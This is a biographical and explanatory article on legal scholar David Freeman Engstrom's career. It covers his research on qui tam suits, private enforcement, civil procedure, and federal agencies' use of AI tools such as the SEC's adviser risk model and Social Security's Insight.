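# David Freeman Engstrom: career and work on civil procedure, administrative law and public-sector AI

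## Education, law practice and appointments at Stanford

David Freeman Engstrom is an American legal scholar who studies how lawsuits and government agencies put laws into effect, and what changes when courts, agencies and lawyers use artificial intelligence. He holds the LSVF professorship at Stanford Law School and co-directs its Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession, which works on the future of legal services and access to the courts. According to his official Stanford Law School biography, *David Freeman Engstrom*, he made the first large-scale empirical study of qui tam suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it and shares in any recovery. He reached a wider audience in 2020 with a report on federal agencies' use of AI, which he co-wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency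 procedures and recommends improvements. Much of his current work concerns the many evictions, debt collection suits and other small cases in state courts.

Engstrom mainly teaches civil procedure and administrative law. Civil procedure is the set of rules for conducting non-criminal lawsuits. Administrative law governs what government agencies may do, how they must make decisions and how courts review their actions. Much of his early research as a professor was on private enforcement, which draws on both fields. In private enforcement, private parties enforce a public law by bringing lawsuits, either instead of or alongside an agency.

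Suppose a warehouse worker loses a promotion and believes that race was the reason. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, gives her a claim, but before suing she must file a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under administrative law, the commission can investigate and try to broker a settlement, but it cannot order a private employer to pay her. If the commission does not resolve the matter, she can sue. Civil procedure then determines how much detail her complaint needs, which records the employer must hand over and whether she may also sue for her co-workers. Her suit is an example of private enforcement. Congress banned job discrimination but left much of the enforcement to workers like her and their lawyers.

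### From history to law

Engstrom earned a degree in history from Dartmouth College in 1993. In *Nora Freeman Engstrom ’02*, a set of Stanford Law School profiles of the professors who joined in 2009, he traced his interest in the legal system to studying the civil rights movement at Dartmouth. For the next two years he taught English and French and coached football with the Mississippi Teacher Corps, at a poor, African-American high school in a Delta town of 4,000 people. He left with a love of teaching and an interest in the design of public institutions, especially where civil rights are at stake.

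Engstrom went to Oxford on a Fulbright scholarship and earned a master's degree in economic and social history there in 1996. The earliest paper on his August 2026 CV is a 1997 Oxford discussion paper on the economic causes of ethnic segregation in post-war Britain. He went on to doctoral work in political science at Yale. From 1997 to 1999 he also directed an evaluation at the university's Edward Zigler Center in Child Development and Social Policy. It covered five high-need schools in Norfolk, Virginia, that were piloting a reform combining the ideas of two Yale scholars, the child psychiatrist James Comer and the psychologist Edward Zigler.

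*Post-Brown Politics, Whole-School Reform, and the Case of Norfolk, Virginia* (2001) is a case study of a city that a federal appeals court had allowed in 1986 to stop busing young children across town to integrate its schools. "Brown" is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against segregated public schools, and whole-school reform means changing how an entire school works rather than adding a program to it. A second article, *Civil Rights Paradox?* (2002), dealt with lawyers and educational equity.

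Engstrom valued his statistical training at Yale, but he had noticed that lawyers drove most of the policy debates he cared about, and he entered Stanford Law School in the fall of 1999. He received his JD in 2002. During law school, he was an articles editor of the *Stanford Law Review* and advised the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation on education, family and community development programs.

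As a law student he also wrote a paper with six co-authors on the 1996 federal welfare law. *Welfare Reauthorization* (Greenberg, Levin-Epstein and colleagues, 2000) describes what the law had changed for children and the issues Congress would face when parts of it came up for renewal in 2002. Under the old system, federal money for cash aid rose and fell with the number of families receiving it. The new law gave each state an essentially fixed sum and wide freedom in how to spend it. It also barred states from using the federal money for a family in which an adult had already received 60 months of aid, with exceptions for up to a fifth of families.

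The welfare rolls fell from five million families in early 1994 to 2.5 million in September 1999, though the decline began before the 1996 law passed. Child poverty fell much more slowly, so the share of poor children on cash aid dropped from 61.5% in 1995 to 43% in 1998. Most families that left welfare found work, typically at wages below the poverty line, but probably about 40% of those who left were not working. The final version, Greenberg and colleagues' *The 1996 Welfare Law* (2002), appeared in the journal *The Future of Children*. Engstrom is listed last of seven authors on both versions, so no single finding can safely be credited to him.

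His next article, *Drawing Lines Between Chevron and Pennhurst* (2004), turned from the politics of federal grants to the legal doctrine behind them. Congress often attaches conditions to the money it gives states, as it does with welfare, and the article concerns what happens when a condition is unclear. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Pennhurst* (1981), a condition binds a state only if Congress stated it plainly. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If an agency read a vague clause in a grant law as a demand on the states, *Pennhurst* favored the state and *Chevron* favored the agency. Engstrom called his approach to this conflict a "functional analysis". A federal court in Massachusetts cited the article in 2010, in a case between the state and the federal health secretary. The conflict no longer arises in quite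 that form because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

Yale awarded Engstrom a PhD with distinction in 2005. His dissertation covered the years before Title VII, when a number of states passed their own laws against job discrimination. New York's 1945 law sent a worker's complaint to a state commission that could hold a hearing and order the employer to stop. In Stanford Law School's profile, Engstrom describes the state laws as the country's first wide-scale experiment in regulating job discrimination, and contrasts their reliance on agencies with Title VII's reliance on courts. He wanted to ask about "paths that could, and perhaps should, be taken in the future." His early work asked who should carry out a public policy, and whether a state, a school, an agency or a court would do it well. Little of it concerned civil procedure.

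### Clerkship and practice

Engstrom learned procedure on the job as a law clerk, from 2002 to 2003, to Judge Diane P. Wood of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which hears appeals from the federal trial courts of Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In an appeal, three judges read the written arguments and the record of the case, usually question the lawyers briefly, and decide whether the trial court made a legal error that matters. A clerk, typically a recent graduate who serves for a year or two, studies the papers, researches the disputed points, often writes the judge a memorandum before the argument and helps draft the opinion afterwards. Clerks see a great deal of procedure because many appeals are decided on procedural questions, such as whether a party appealed in time or raised the point at trial. Wood had been a law professor at the University of Chicago before joining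 the court, and in 2023 she became director of the American Law Institute, where Engstrom now leads the drafting of a project on small civil cases.

He spent the next year in Washington, working part-time at the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering while he was a visiting researcher at Georgetown's law school. In 2004 he moved to Yale Law School for a year as a John M. Olin Fellow in Law, Economics, and Public Policy and completed his dissertation there.

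Engstrom then practiced full time from 2006 to 2009 as an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner, at Kellogg, Huber, Hansen, Todd, Evans & Figel, a boutique Washington firm that specializes in trials and Supreme Court cases. According to a 2022 Stanford Law School biography, *LSVF Professor in Law and Co-Director, Stanford Center on the Legal Profession*, his cases ranged from national class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue for a large group with the same complaint, to challenges to regulations. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group that had him on a panel in 2012, says he practiced for four years, mostly at this firm.

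Engstrom has remained involved in litigation. His CV lists seven briefs to the US Supreme Court between 2013 and 2025 on which he was the lead signatory. He filed all of them as an *amicus curiae*, someone who is not a party to a case but offers the court an argument about it. In 2021 he was counsel for plaintiffs' lawyers who opposed a proposed class settlement in the lawsuits over Roundup, a weedkiller that the plaintiffs blame for their cancers. The judge rejected the settlement that May. In April 2026 he filed an amicus brief in the same litigation about a proposed national settlement.

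### Posts at Stanford

Stanford hired Engstrom as an assistant professor in 2009, at the same time as his wife, Nora Freeman Engstrom, a scholar of tort law and legal ethics who has co-written much of his later work. He became an associate professor in 2012 and a full professor in 2014. Administrative law and civil procedure have remained his main courses. According to his CV, he has taught each of them in eleven different years since 2010. He added federal courts and federalism in the 2010s and a course on access to justice in 2023.

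From 2015 to 2021 he was also the Bernard D. Bergreen Faculty Scholar, and in 2021 he became the LSVF Professor of Law. The LSVF professorship is an endowed chair, which means that the university invests a donor's gift and uses the returns to help pay for the professor's salary and research. The holder does the same work as any other professor, so the distinction is mostly in being chosen. Stanford University's *Endowed Positions at Stanford* lists "The LSVF Professorship" under his name without spelling out the initials, although most of the law school's other chairs have a person's full name.

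Between 2018 and 2021 he was also the law school's associate dean for strategic initiatives, responsible for research and programs in law and technology and in public policy. He led the effort to shape what the school offered on law and digital technology. His own work turned toward AI around the time of his appointment. None of the scholarly articles he published before 2018 has AI in its title. He began advising ACUS on AI that year, and by 2020 and 2021 he was co-teaching Stanford courses on AI and the rule of law and on how to govern AI. He also chaired the school's task force on life after COVID in 2020 and 2021. When his term as associate dean ended, he became co-director of the Rhode Center.

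### Outside roles

Engstrom has been an elected fellow of the American Bar Foundation, an institute for empirical research on law, since 2016 and an elected member of the American Law Institute since 2017, according to Stanford University's *David Freeman Engstrom*. The American Law Institute is a private society of judges, lawyers and professors, and its influence comes from its publications. Some restate existing law in an orderly form, and others, titled "principles", recommend what courts and legislatures should do. The publications are not binding, but American judges cite them often.

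Engstrom became a public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) in 2020, after two years as an adviser on the AI project. ACUS has issued hundreds of recommendations since 1968, and many have led to reforms by agencies, Congress, the President or the federal courts' governing body. The assembly that adopts them includes a chair whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, ten other presidential appointees, 50 senior federal officials, and public members from outside the federal government. Engstrom began a second term in August 2024, as Stanford Law School's *David Freeman Engstrom and Mila Sohoni Reappointed to ACUS* announced, and has since become a senior fellow. The university's profile of him still has his old title.

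He also takes on outside work as counsel or consultant. His Stanford Law School biography lists law firms, major corporations, government agencies, universities and an unnamed "leading litigation finance company" as clients. Such companies pay the costs of other people's lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, so this client is relevant to Engstrom's writing on who should be allowed to own and finance legal services.

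## Research on private lawsuits and civil procedure, 2009-2018

When a legislature bans something, it also has to decide who will enforce the ban. It can give the job to an agency, let private people sue, or do both. Most of what Engstrom published in his first decade at Stanford is about that choice and its consequences.

He started with a history of job discrimination law from 1943 to 1972, *The Lost Origins of American Fair Employment Law* (2011), which returned to the subject of his dissertation. Title VII is now one of the statutes Americans most closely associate with private lawsuits. The state laws that came before it relied on agencies instead, so Congress had a working alternative to lawsuits in 1964. The article won the American Society for Legal History's Cromwell prize.

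Other fields moved the same way. Engstrom's *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* (2013) reports that the government brought more suits to enforce federal statutes than private parties did for most of the years from 1942 to the mid-1950s. Since the early 1960s, private suits have far outnumbered the government's. In 2011, federal courts received more than 40,000 new cases under laws on securities, antitrust, job discrimination, debt collection and a few other subjects. Private suits were virtually unknown in most of these areas in 1960.

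Supporters of private enforcement argue that insiders know things agencies do not, and that lawsuits continue when an agency is short of money or too friendly with the industry it regulates. The usual economic objection is that plaintiffs ignore other people's costs. If a suit has an even chance of winning $100,000 and would cost the plaintiff $30,000, she will sue, because her expected recovery is $50,000. If the defendant then spends $60,000 and the court $10,000, the case has cost $100,000 in total, which may be more than the deterrence is worth. Engstrom accepted this logic but thought critics overused it. Where a company can hide its wrongdoing, an agency may never find it, and some wasteful lawsuits may be better than no enforcement.

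### How a qui tam suit works

Engstrom studied the False Claims Act, which authorizes qui tam suits, to see how a mixed system performs. The act dates from the Civil War, but Congress gave it its modern form in 1986, when it strengthened the law amid worry about cheating by defense contractors. Relators, the people who bring these suits, filed 30 in 1987 and more than 600 a year in 2011 and 2012, most of them about health care.

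Suppose a bookkeeper learns that her clinic billed Medicare $2 million for tests it never ran, in 200 separate claims. She files a complaint under seal and serves it only on the government, so the clinic doesn't know about it. The Justice Department has 60 days to investigate, and courts often give it longer. It can dismiss or settle the case over her objection, join the case and take charge of it, or decline to join and let her pursue it alone. The False Claims Act also has a first-to-file bar, which the Congressional Research Service (2013) describes as a rule against copycat suits, and it bars most suits based on facts that are already public.

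If the bookkeeper wins, the clinic owes three times the fraud, or $6 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. The penalty was $5,500 to $11,000 when Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, described the system, so 200 claims would add at least $1.1 million. Her share of the $7.1 million depends partly on the department's decision:

| Justice Department's decision | Relator's share | In this example |
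|---|---|---|
| Joins the case | 15% to 25% | About $1.07 million to $1.78 million |
| Declines | 25% to 30% | About $1.78 million to $2.13 million |

The Treasury gets the rest. Congress set the higher rate to encourage relators to continue their cases alone when officials refused for political reasons to act.

However, if the clinic also fired the bookkeeper, she could keep everything she won for the firing but at most 30% of what was recovered for the fraud. She and the clinic could then both gain, at the taxpayer's expense, by settling the fraud claim for less and the firing claim for more. The department can veto settlements to prevent this.

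### Three studies of qui tam suits

By 2012 business groups were calling qui tam litigation a gold rush, and whistleblowers' lawyers were accusing the Justice Department of choosing cases arbitrarily. Neither side had much data. According to Stanford Law School, Engstrom gathered some by sending the department Freedom of Information Act requests and downloading about 5,000 docket sheets, the courts' running logs of each case, from 90 district court websites. Five first-year law students, called "Team Qui Tam", helped review and code the cases. He also interviewed about two dozen lawyers and officials.

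The first two studies cover more than 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011. Roughly 3,000 others were still under seal. Many of those were recent, but some had stayed sealed after they closed, and Engstrom warned that his data probably overrepresented cases that the department had joined.

In *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, Engstrom (2012) tested and mostly rejected two complaints about the people who bring the suits. The first was that "professional" relators, who file repeatedly, dominate the system, and the second was that specialized law firms are to blame for its growth and excesses. Repeat relators filed nearly a fifth of the suits, which surprised him. They won less often than first-timers but recovered substantially more when they won. Specialized firms won more often than less experienced ones and exposed larger frauds.

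Engstrom found weaker results for some private enforcers. Business competitors who sue as relators often succeed but recover small sums, perhaps because the suit is part of a wider commercial dispute, as law professor Rebecca Tushnet noted on her blog (*Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs*, 2012). Lawyers who had left the Justice Department to represent relators were far more likely than other lawyers to persuade the department to join a case, yet they recovered $10.6 million less per win, as Kathleen Boozang reported in a review for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new scholarship. Engstrom thought this strengthened concern about a revolving door.

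The second study examined the department's own role. Between 1986 and 2011, the department joined about a quarter of the suits. Around 90% of those recovered money, while about 90% of the ones it declined did not. The suits it joined brought in roughly $24 billion, or 94% of all the money recovered. The department may be good at spotting strong cases, or its support may turn ordinary cases into strong ones, since its involvement raises the threat of barring a company from government business, which many contractors could not survive.

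Engstrom estimated how each feature of a qui tam suit changed the Justice Department's likelihood of joining it when the other measured features stayed the same. A Fortune 100 defendant lowered the likelihood by about seven percentage points, and a leading defense contractor as defendant lowered it by about eight. A law firm with at least ten earlier qui tam suits raised it by about nine. He found that last result troubling because a department short of staff was helping the lawyers who needed it least. But he could not measure the strength of the evidence in each case, so some of these gaps may reflect weaker suits against big companies.

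Engstrom used a 1994 court ruling as a cleaner test of whether the department can tell good cases from bad. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the department had no absolute veto over a settlement unless it had joined the case. This gave the department a new reason to join suits there, whatever their merits, and it became about 14 percentage points more likely to do so. If it had already been choosing the best suits, the extra ones should have been weaker and lowered the average recovery in joined cases. This apparently happened, as the gap between joined and declined cases shrank by about $29 million compared with the rest of the country. But the result was no longer statistically significant when Engstrom used a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to a few enormous recoveries, so it is fairly weak evidence that the department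 can pick good cases.

He found little evidence that politics drove these decisions. The department joined 43% of defense suits in 2004, the highest rate in the period, although critics had accused George W. Bush's administration of suppressing fraud cases against military contractors. The department almost never used its power to dismiss suits. He found no dismissals by the department in a close reading of 460 randomly chosen cases, and 30 in a search of the full set of dockets. In January 2018, after these studies, the department told its lawyers to consider dismissing weak suits more often.

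If staffing and the defendant's size also affect which claims the department pursues, judges cannot safely infer that the claims it leaves out are weak. A federal appeals court drew that inference in 2011, in a suit in which the department had pursued seven defendants and left out more than 400 others. The court wrote that the claims against the others "presumably lacked merit". In a Jotwell review, Boozang accepted the point but noted that Engstrom had not tested whether his results held for health cases alone, which make up much of the docket.

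In the third study, *Private Enforcement's Pathways* (2014), Engstrom expanded the data to nearly 6,000 suits and examined how private enforcement changes the law over time. The paper opens with Johnson & Johnson's agreement to pay $2.2 billion in a settlement, partly over claims that it had marketed drugs for unapproved uses. The whistleblowers, all former employees, divided $168 million. Payouts of that size had encouraged talk of a gold rush, but Engstrom looked at filings, recoveries and the amount recovered per filing and rejected the idea that the system was out of control.

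He was more worried about the kinds of conduct the suits targeted. The number of defendants per suit had risen markedly, which fits the complaint that relators had moved from plain cheating, such as overbilling, to industry-wide practices of doubtful legality, such as health care kickbacks. Congress had not given private people a right to sue under the anti-kickback law, so relators argued that a bill to Medicare was false if it resulted from a kickback. Case studies of kickbacks, drug pricing and oil and gas royalties convinced him that relators had often sued over conduct the government already knew about and had left alone. They had extended the law in ways public prosecutors might never have, and the Justice Department's control seemed to be weakening as the number of suits grew.

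It is harder to say whether that is undemocratic. Engstrom conceded that Congress or the agencies may have quietly approved of the suits, and no one can observe how the law would have developed without them. *Legislating for Litigation*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that when Congress relies on private suits, it also tends to take a larger part in making the policy. On that view, power moves from agencies partly to courts and litigants and partly to elected legislators.

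Engstrom used this research in a 2016 Supreme Court case, *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*. The parents of a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic had sued the clinic's owner as relators, because unlicensed and unsupervised staff had treated her while the clinic billed Medicaid. The Court had to decide whether a bill can be fraudulent merely because it omits that the provider broke the rules. The amicus brief by Engstrom (2016) supported the parents and cited *Private Enforcement's Pathways* throughout. The Court unanimously held that such a bill can be fraudulent, but only if the broken rule was material to the government's decision to pay. Four of his other briefs to the Court, filed between 2013 and 2017, supported pension funds in disputes over time limits in securities class actions.

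### Agencies as gatekeepers

The Justice Department's control over qui tam suits is unusual, and many scholars wanted to give other agencies something like it. *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* is Engstrom's general treatment of the idea. He sorted the possible powers by five design choices:

| Design choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | Affirmative: the law gives the agency control over private suits | Residual: the agency can only take part as an outsider, for example by filing a brief |
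| Scale | Retail: it judges one suit at a time | Wholesale: it decides whether a whole type of suit may go ahead |
| Force | Binding: courts must follow its decision | Advisory: courts may disagree |
| Role | Passive: it lets a suit through or stops it | Active: it can also take the suit over |
| If the agency does nothing | Veto: the suit goes ahead | License: the suit cannot go ahead |

The case for gatekeeping is that an agency sees lawsuits across a whole field, while a judge sees only one. The agency can stop suits that cost more than they are worth, block collusive settlements, and help outmatched lawyers while leaving capable ones alone. Standard litigation reforms are much cruder. A cap on damages, for instance, discourages strong claims along with weak ones.

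Engstrom acknowledged that putting an agency in charge of private suits carries risks. Legislatures allow these suits partly because agencies can fall under the influence of the industries they regulate, and agency control may bring that problem back. An agency may also judge cases badly or favor those that make it look good, like the "belt-notcher" he had described in the qui tam study, which protects its win rate by picking easy cases. Paying relators extra to sue without the government, as the False Claims Act does, guards against a timid agency but makes it more expensive for a good one to leave cases in private hands.

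Engstrom applied the idea to job discrimination. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court had made it much harder for workers to bring large class actions. He proposed that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission stop processing the individual charges that workers must file before they sue. In return, it would gain substantial power over class actions and other suits about an employer's general practices.

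Mark Seidenfeld, an administrative law scholar who reviewed the article for Jotwell, took it as strong support for wholesale gatekeeping and more guarded support for retail gatekeeping. He pointed out that Engstrom had not discussed what happens when wholesale decisions become too political. An administration hostile to a law could close off a whole category of suits. As a partial answer, Seidenfeld said that an agency would usually have to make such a decision through rulemaking, where the public can see it and object.

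Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner raised a deeper objection, though they were not writing about Engstrom's proposal. In *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (Harvard Law Review, 2014), they argued that public enforcers often seek large awards for self-interested reasons, much as private lawyers do. If so, an agency may be no better than a relator at weighing the public's costs and benefits. Engstrom knew the argument, called it "elegant" in a footnote and built self-interested agencies into his own analysis. He answered that careful design can limit the damage, and that gatekeeping is "hardly a panacea". His qui tam data strengthen the objection, however, because the best-developed gatekeeper in the country had hardly ever blocked a bad case. Any agency that cares about its budget and reputation would have much the same reasons to leave weak suits alone.

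### Twombly, Iqbal and the trouble with counting

*The Twiqbal Puzzle and Empirical Study of Civil Procedure* (2013) takes its name from two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). Before them, a judge was supposed to dismiss a complaint at the outset only if clearly no set of facts could support the claim. *Twombly*, an antitrust case, required enough facts to make the claim plausible, and *Iqbal* confirmed that the rule applied to all federal civil suits. A warehouse worker denied a promotion, for example, can no longer just write that race was the reason. She needs supporting facts, and the best ones may be in company files that she usually cannot demand until her complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

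Comparing how often judges dismissed cases before and after the decisions does not reliably show whether good claims were shut out, because litigants also change their behavior. Researchers call this a selection effect, and Engstrom stressed that studies of civil litigation have to account for it. Suppose that before the decisions workers filed 1,000 suits, employers asked judges to dismiss 200, and judges dismissed 80. Afterwards, 100 workers with thin evidence did not sue, and employers, now more hopeful, sought dismissal in 300 of the remaining 900 cases and won 120 times. Judges granted 40% of the requests in both periods, so a simple comparison finds no effect, although 40 more workers lost at the outset and another 100 never sued. A comparison can also overstate the effect. If plaintiffs take a while to adjust, dismissals may jump at first and then fall back as lawyers learn to write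 fuller complaints. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited Engstrom's article in 2014, in a case about its own state's pleading standard.

### The history of the class action

Two later articles returned to history and to the question of who should control enforcement. *Jacobins at Justice* (2017) deals with the Carter Justice Department's failed attempt in 1978 to replace class actions over small losses with a "public action", which a private person could bring in the government's name and the department could take over, much like a qui tam suit. *"Not Merely There To Help the Men"* (2018) connects the modern class action to early equal pay laws and the women who used them. *Smithsonian* magazine later featured the article in a story about women who sued General Motors for equal pay. On October 2, 2017, Engstrom published an essay in the *New York Times* titled "Let Wronged Workers Join Together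 for Justice". The Supreme Court heard arguments that day over whether employers could make workers give up the right to sue as a group, and it ruled for the employers the following May.

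## The turn to AI in government agencies, from 2018

Engstrom's qui tam research was about how an agency picks the cases worth pursuing, and by the late 2010s some agencies had software to help them do this. The earliest AI event on Engstrom's CV is a New York University conference on November 30, 2018, where he spoke about the role of government. He had become the associate dean responsible for law and technology that year.

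In the winter of 2019 Engstrom taught *Administering by Algorithm*, a policy practicum in which students research a current policy problem. His co-teachers were Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor of law and political science, Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at NYU, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court. The course contributed to a report commissioned by the chair's office at the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). About three dozen lawyers and computer scientists worked on the report.

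Engstrom explained the motive in a 2020 interview with Federal News Network. He said the debate about government AI had focused on criminal justice, especially software that scores defendants for bail or predicts crime for the police. Few people were looking at the civil side, where agencies award benefits, grant patents and regulate markets, and where he saw "a quiet revolution going on". Agencies also knew little about each other's work. When the team brought officials together at NYU in February 2019, it found technologists who worked down the street from one another but did not know what the others were building.

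### The canvass of 142 agencies

In *Government by Algorithm* (2020), Engstrom, Ho and colleagues started from ACUS's list of roughly 300 federal agencies. They dropped military and intelligence bodies and agencies with fewer than 400 employees, which left 142. They tried surveying officials but got better results by searching the web agency by agency, which they did from January to August 2019. They counted any machine learning tool that an agency had deployed, or considered deploying, for a core function. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules people wrote. They excluded pure research and ordinary statistics.

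| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies planning, testing or using AI | 64 of 142 | 45% |
| Uses in full operation | 53 of 157 | About a third |
| Uses that agency staff built themselves | 84 of 157 | 53% |
| Uses clearly high in technical sophistication | About 19 of 157 | 12% |
| Uses with too little public detail to rate | About 96 of 157 | 61% |

The 45% figure includes agencies that had only plans for AI, so it overstates how many were running it. The ten agencies with the most uses accounted for about half of the 157, led by the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs (12) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (10).

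Agencies most often used AI to collect and analyze information for policymaking, such as consumer complaints or reports of bad reactions to drugs. Enforcement came second, followed by public services (such as chatbots), internal management, and adjudication (deciding individual claims to a benefit or right). Engstrom told Federal News Network that the team had found few if any fully automated decisions.

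The computer scientists on the team rated a simple statistical classifier as low in sophistication and deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, as high. They could rate only about 61 uses, of which 31% were high. Some agencies' descriptions looked to them like marketing.

These findings describe 2019. Agencies now publish their own lists of AI uses under an executive order from December 2020, and the government's combined inventory for 2024 had more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies. That is over ten times the 2019 total, but the difference doesn't reliably measure growth, because officials can list tools that no outsider could have found on the web and the inventory uses a wider definition of AI.

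The share built in-house surprised people who assumed that government buys its algorithms from contractors. Engstrom and his co-authors welcomed this, because someone who knows the job is more likely to build a tool that fits it. The Patent and Trademark Office had piloted an advanced search tool called Sigma but dropped it because it sped up only examiners with a computer science background. The Social Security Administration had more success with Kurt Glaze, a staff attorney who taught himself to develop software and built what he would have wanted when he was deciding cases. His unit had been allowed to hire only attorneys, so Gerald Ray, an appeals judge who became its deputy executive director, had looked for attorneys who could program.

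Christopher Walker, an administrative law scholar who reviewed the report for Jotwell, called it "a massive contribution". He noticed that most of the agencies experimenting with AI had substantial resources, while immigration and veterans' agencies seemed to be doing little. He liked the report's suggestion that agencies unable to build or buy AI tools borrow them, for example by working with universities or other agencies.

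### An enforcement tool at the SEC

Engstrom wrote the chapter on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets. One of the agency's tools helps staff decide which investment advisers to look into. Advisers who manage more than $25 million must file an annual form describing their business, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history.

The software first turns the filings into usable text. A topic model then groups words that tend to appear together, without being given the topics in advance. Finally, a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, compares each filing with those of advisers whom staff previously referred to the enforcement division. It marks the adviser as high, medium or low priority and roughly indicates which features mattered most, before a person decides what to do next.

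The model learns from past referrals, and nobody has a full list of past frauds. If examiners had always concentrated on small firms, the model would send them back to small firms, and the new referrals would seem to confirm the pattern. Researchers have described the same loop in software that directs police patrols. Cheaters also change their methods, and an adviser who understood the model could reword a filing to get past it. Big banks employ people who could do this and most small firms don't, so enforcement could drift toward small firms for reasons unrelated to guilt.

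SEC enforcement staff acted as a check on the tool. They were free to ignore it, and they were not satisfied with a bare "high risk" label on dozens of pages. They wanted to know which passage had caused it, which pushed the agency's technologists to make the model easier to explain. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020), Engstrom and Ho called this a kind of "internal" due process, but noted that the SEC could make the tool mandatory at any time. They also suggested that cheaper detection might halt or reverse the long shift from agency enforcement to private lawsuits, the subject of much of Engstrom's earlier work.

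### An adjudication tool at Social Security

The Social Security Administration received more than 2.5 million disability claims in 2016, and almost 700,000 reached the hearing stage. Its judges award benefits at very different rates. In one region in 2018, one judge awarded them in 8% of cases and another in 98%. Each office assigns its cases at random, and Engstrom and Ho calculated that chance could not explain the spread.

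Glaze's tool, Insight, checks draft decisions for more than 30 kinds of possible error. If a judge writes that a claimant can lift no more than ten pounds but could still work as a warehouse packer, Insight can compare the finding with the job's physical demands in the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and flag the conflict. It also flags simpler errors, such as a citation to a regulation that does not exist. The tool was feasible because the agency had already mapped its disability rules as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible case types, which few other agencies have done.

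By the time of the report, staff had used Insight about 200,000 times at the agency's Appeals Council and 70,000 times at the hearing stage. The evidence that it helped was mixed. In a survey by the agency's inspector general, 80% of respondents found the flags accurate, but only 30% thought Insight made case processing faster. Some flags depended on job descriptions from the 1990s. A busy judge who comes to trust the flags may also stop looking for errors that Insight does not flag.

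### Why court review fits badly

American law generally requires agencies to explain actions that affect people's rights, but the most advanced machine learning models produce results that even their engineers cannot fully explain. Most scholars had approached this conflict through the Constitution. Engstrom and Ho expected judges to address it mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them, but doubted that judges would do it well.

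A lawsuit usually corrects one person's result, even when a faulty model has made the same mistake in thousands of cases. In Arkansas, for example, nurses decided how many hours of home care disabled Medicaid patients needed until the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm. The patients' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout that was extremely hard to scrutinize. A state court stopped the program in 2018 because the state had failed to give proper notice of the change, not because of any fault in the algorithm.

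A challenger often can't get even a printout, because trade secrecy may protect a contractor's code and privacy law protects the claimants' records on which an agency trained its model. Models also change. The SEC's adviser tool learns from a growing pool of referrals, so the version a court examines may not be the one that flagged the plaintiff. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts also mostly cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action against someone. Engstrom and Ho thought AI might help here, because an agency that writes its priorities into code gives a judge something definite to examine in place of its staff's scattered hunches.

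Public comment before adoption is the other standard safeguard. Agencies must publish many proposed rules and consider the public's responses, but none had yet put an algorithm through this process. Engstrom and Ho favored it for tools that leave staff little real discretion or that shift benefits between groups. They were warier of it for enforcement tools, because publishing details could teach people how to avoid detection. They also considered an oversight board inside each agency, but worried that it would take up scarce technical staff and still not know how the tools performed.

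### Prospective benchmarking

Their own proposal, prospective benchmarking, was meant to supply that knowledge. An agency that adopts an AI tool would have people decide a random set of cases the old way, without the tool, and compare the results with the tool's.

Suppose Social Security handles 10,000 cases with a tool like Insight but holds back 1,000 at random. Experienced reviewers then check the held-back cases and 1,000 of the others, without knowing which are which:

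| Type of case | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic back pain | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All other conditions | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Total | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

The tool reduces errors overall but doubles them for people with back pain. A judge hearing one claimant's appeal could not detect this. The agency could fix the tool or switch it off for those cases. However, the held-back group has 40 more errors than it would have had with the tool.

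The random draw is essential. Social Security had reported gains from another tool, which let staff handle similar appeals one after another, but managers had chosen whether to use it, and the better managers may have signed up first. The size of the gain is also uncertain. *Government by Algorithm* reports a 12% cut in processing time and 7.5% fewer drafts sent back, while the article by Engstrom and Ho reports a 7% rise in productivity and 12.5% fewer errors.

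Engstrom and Ho listed several weaknesses in their idea. People who have worked with Insight may learn to look only for what it flags, so their decisions would no longer be an independent test. Staff who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the held-back cases, and staff who like the tool may put in less effort. Assigning experienced staff and having them work in teams would help with some of this. Benchmarking would also be much more expensive in enforcement than in benefits work. If one adviser in a hundred is committing fraud, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten who are, and the SEC would have to investigate all 1,000 properly to find them.

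It is also unclear who would make agencies test their AI tools. Congress or the President could order it, and courts could treat the use of an untested tool as arbitrary. Engstrom and Ho doubted that many agencies would volunteer, since an agency gains more from advertising a tool's success than from finding out that it fails.

### Legitimacy and discrimination

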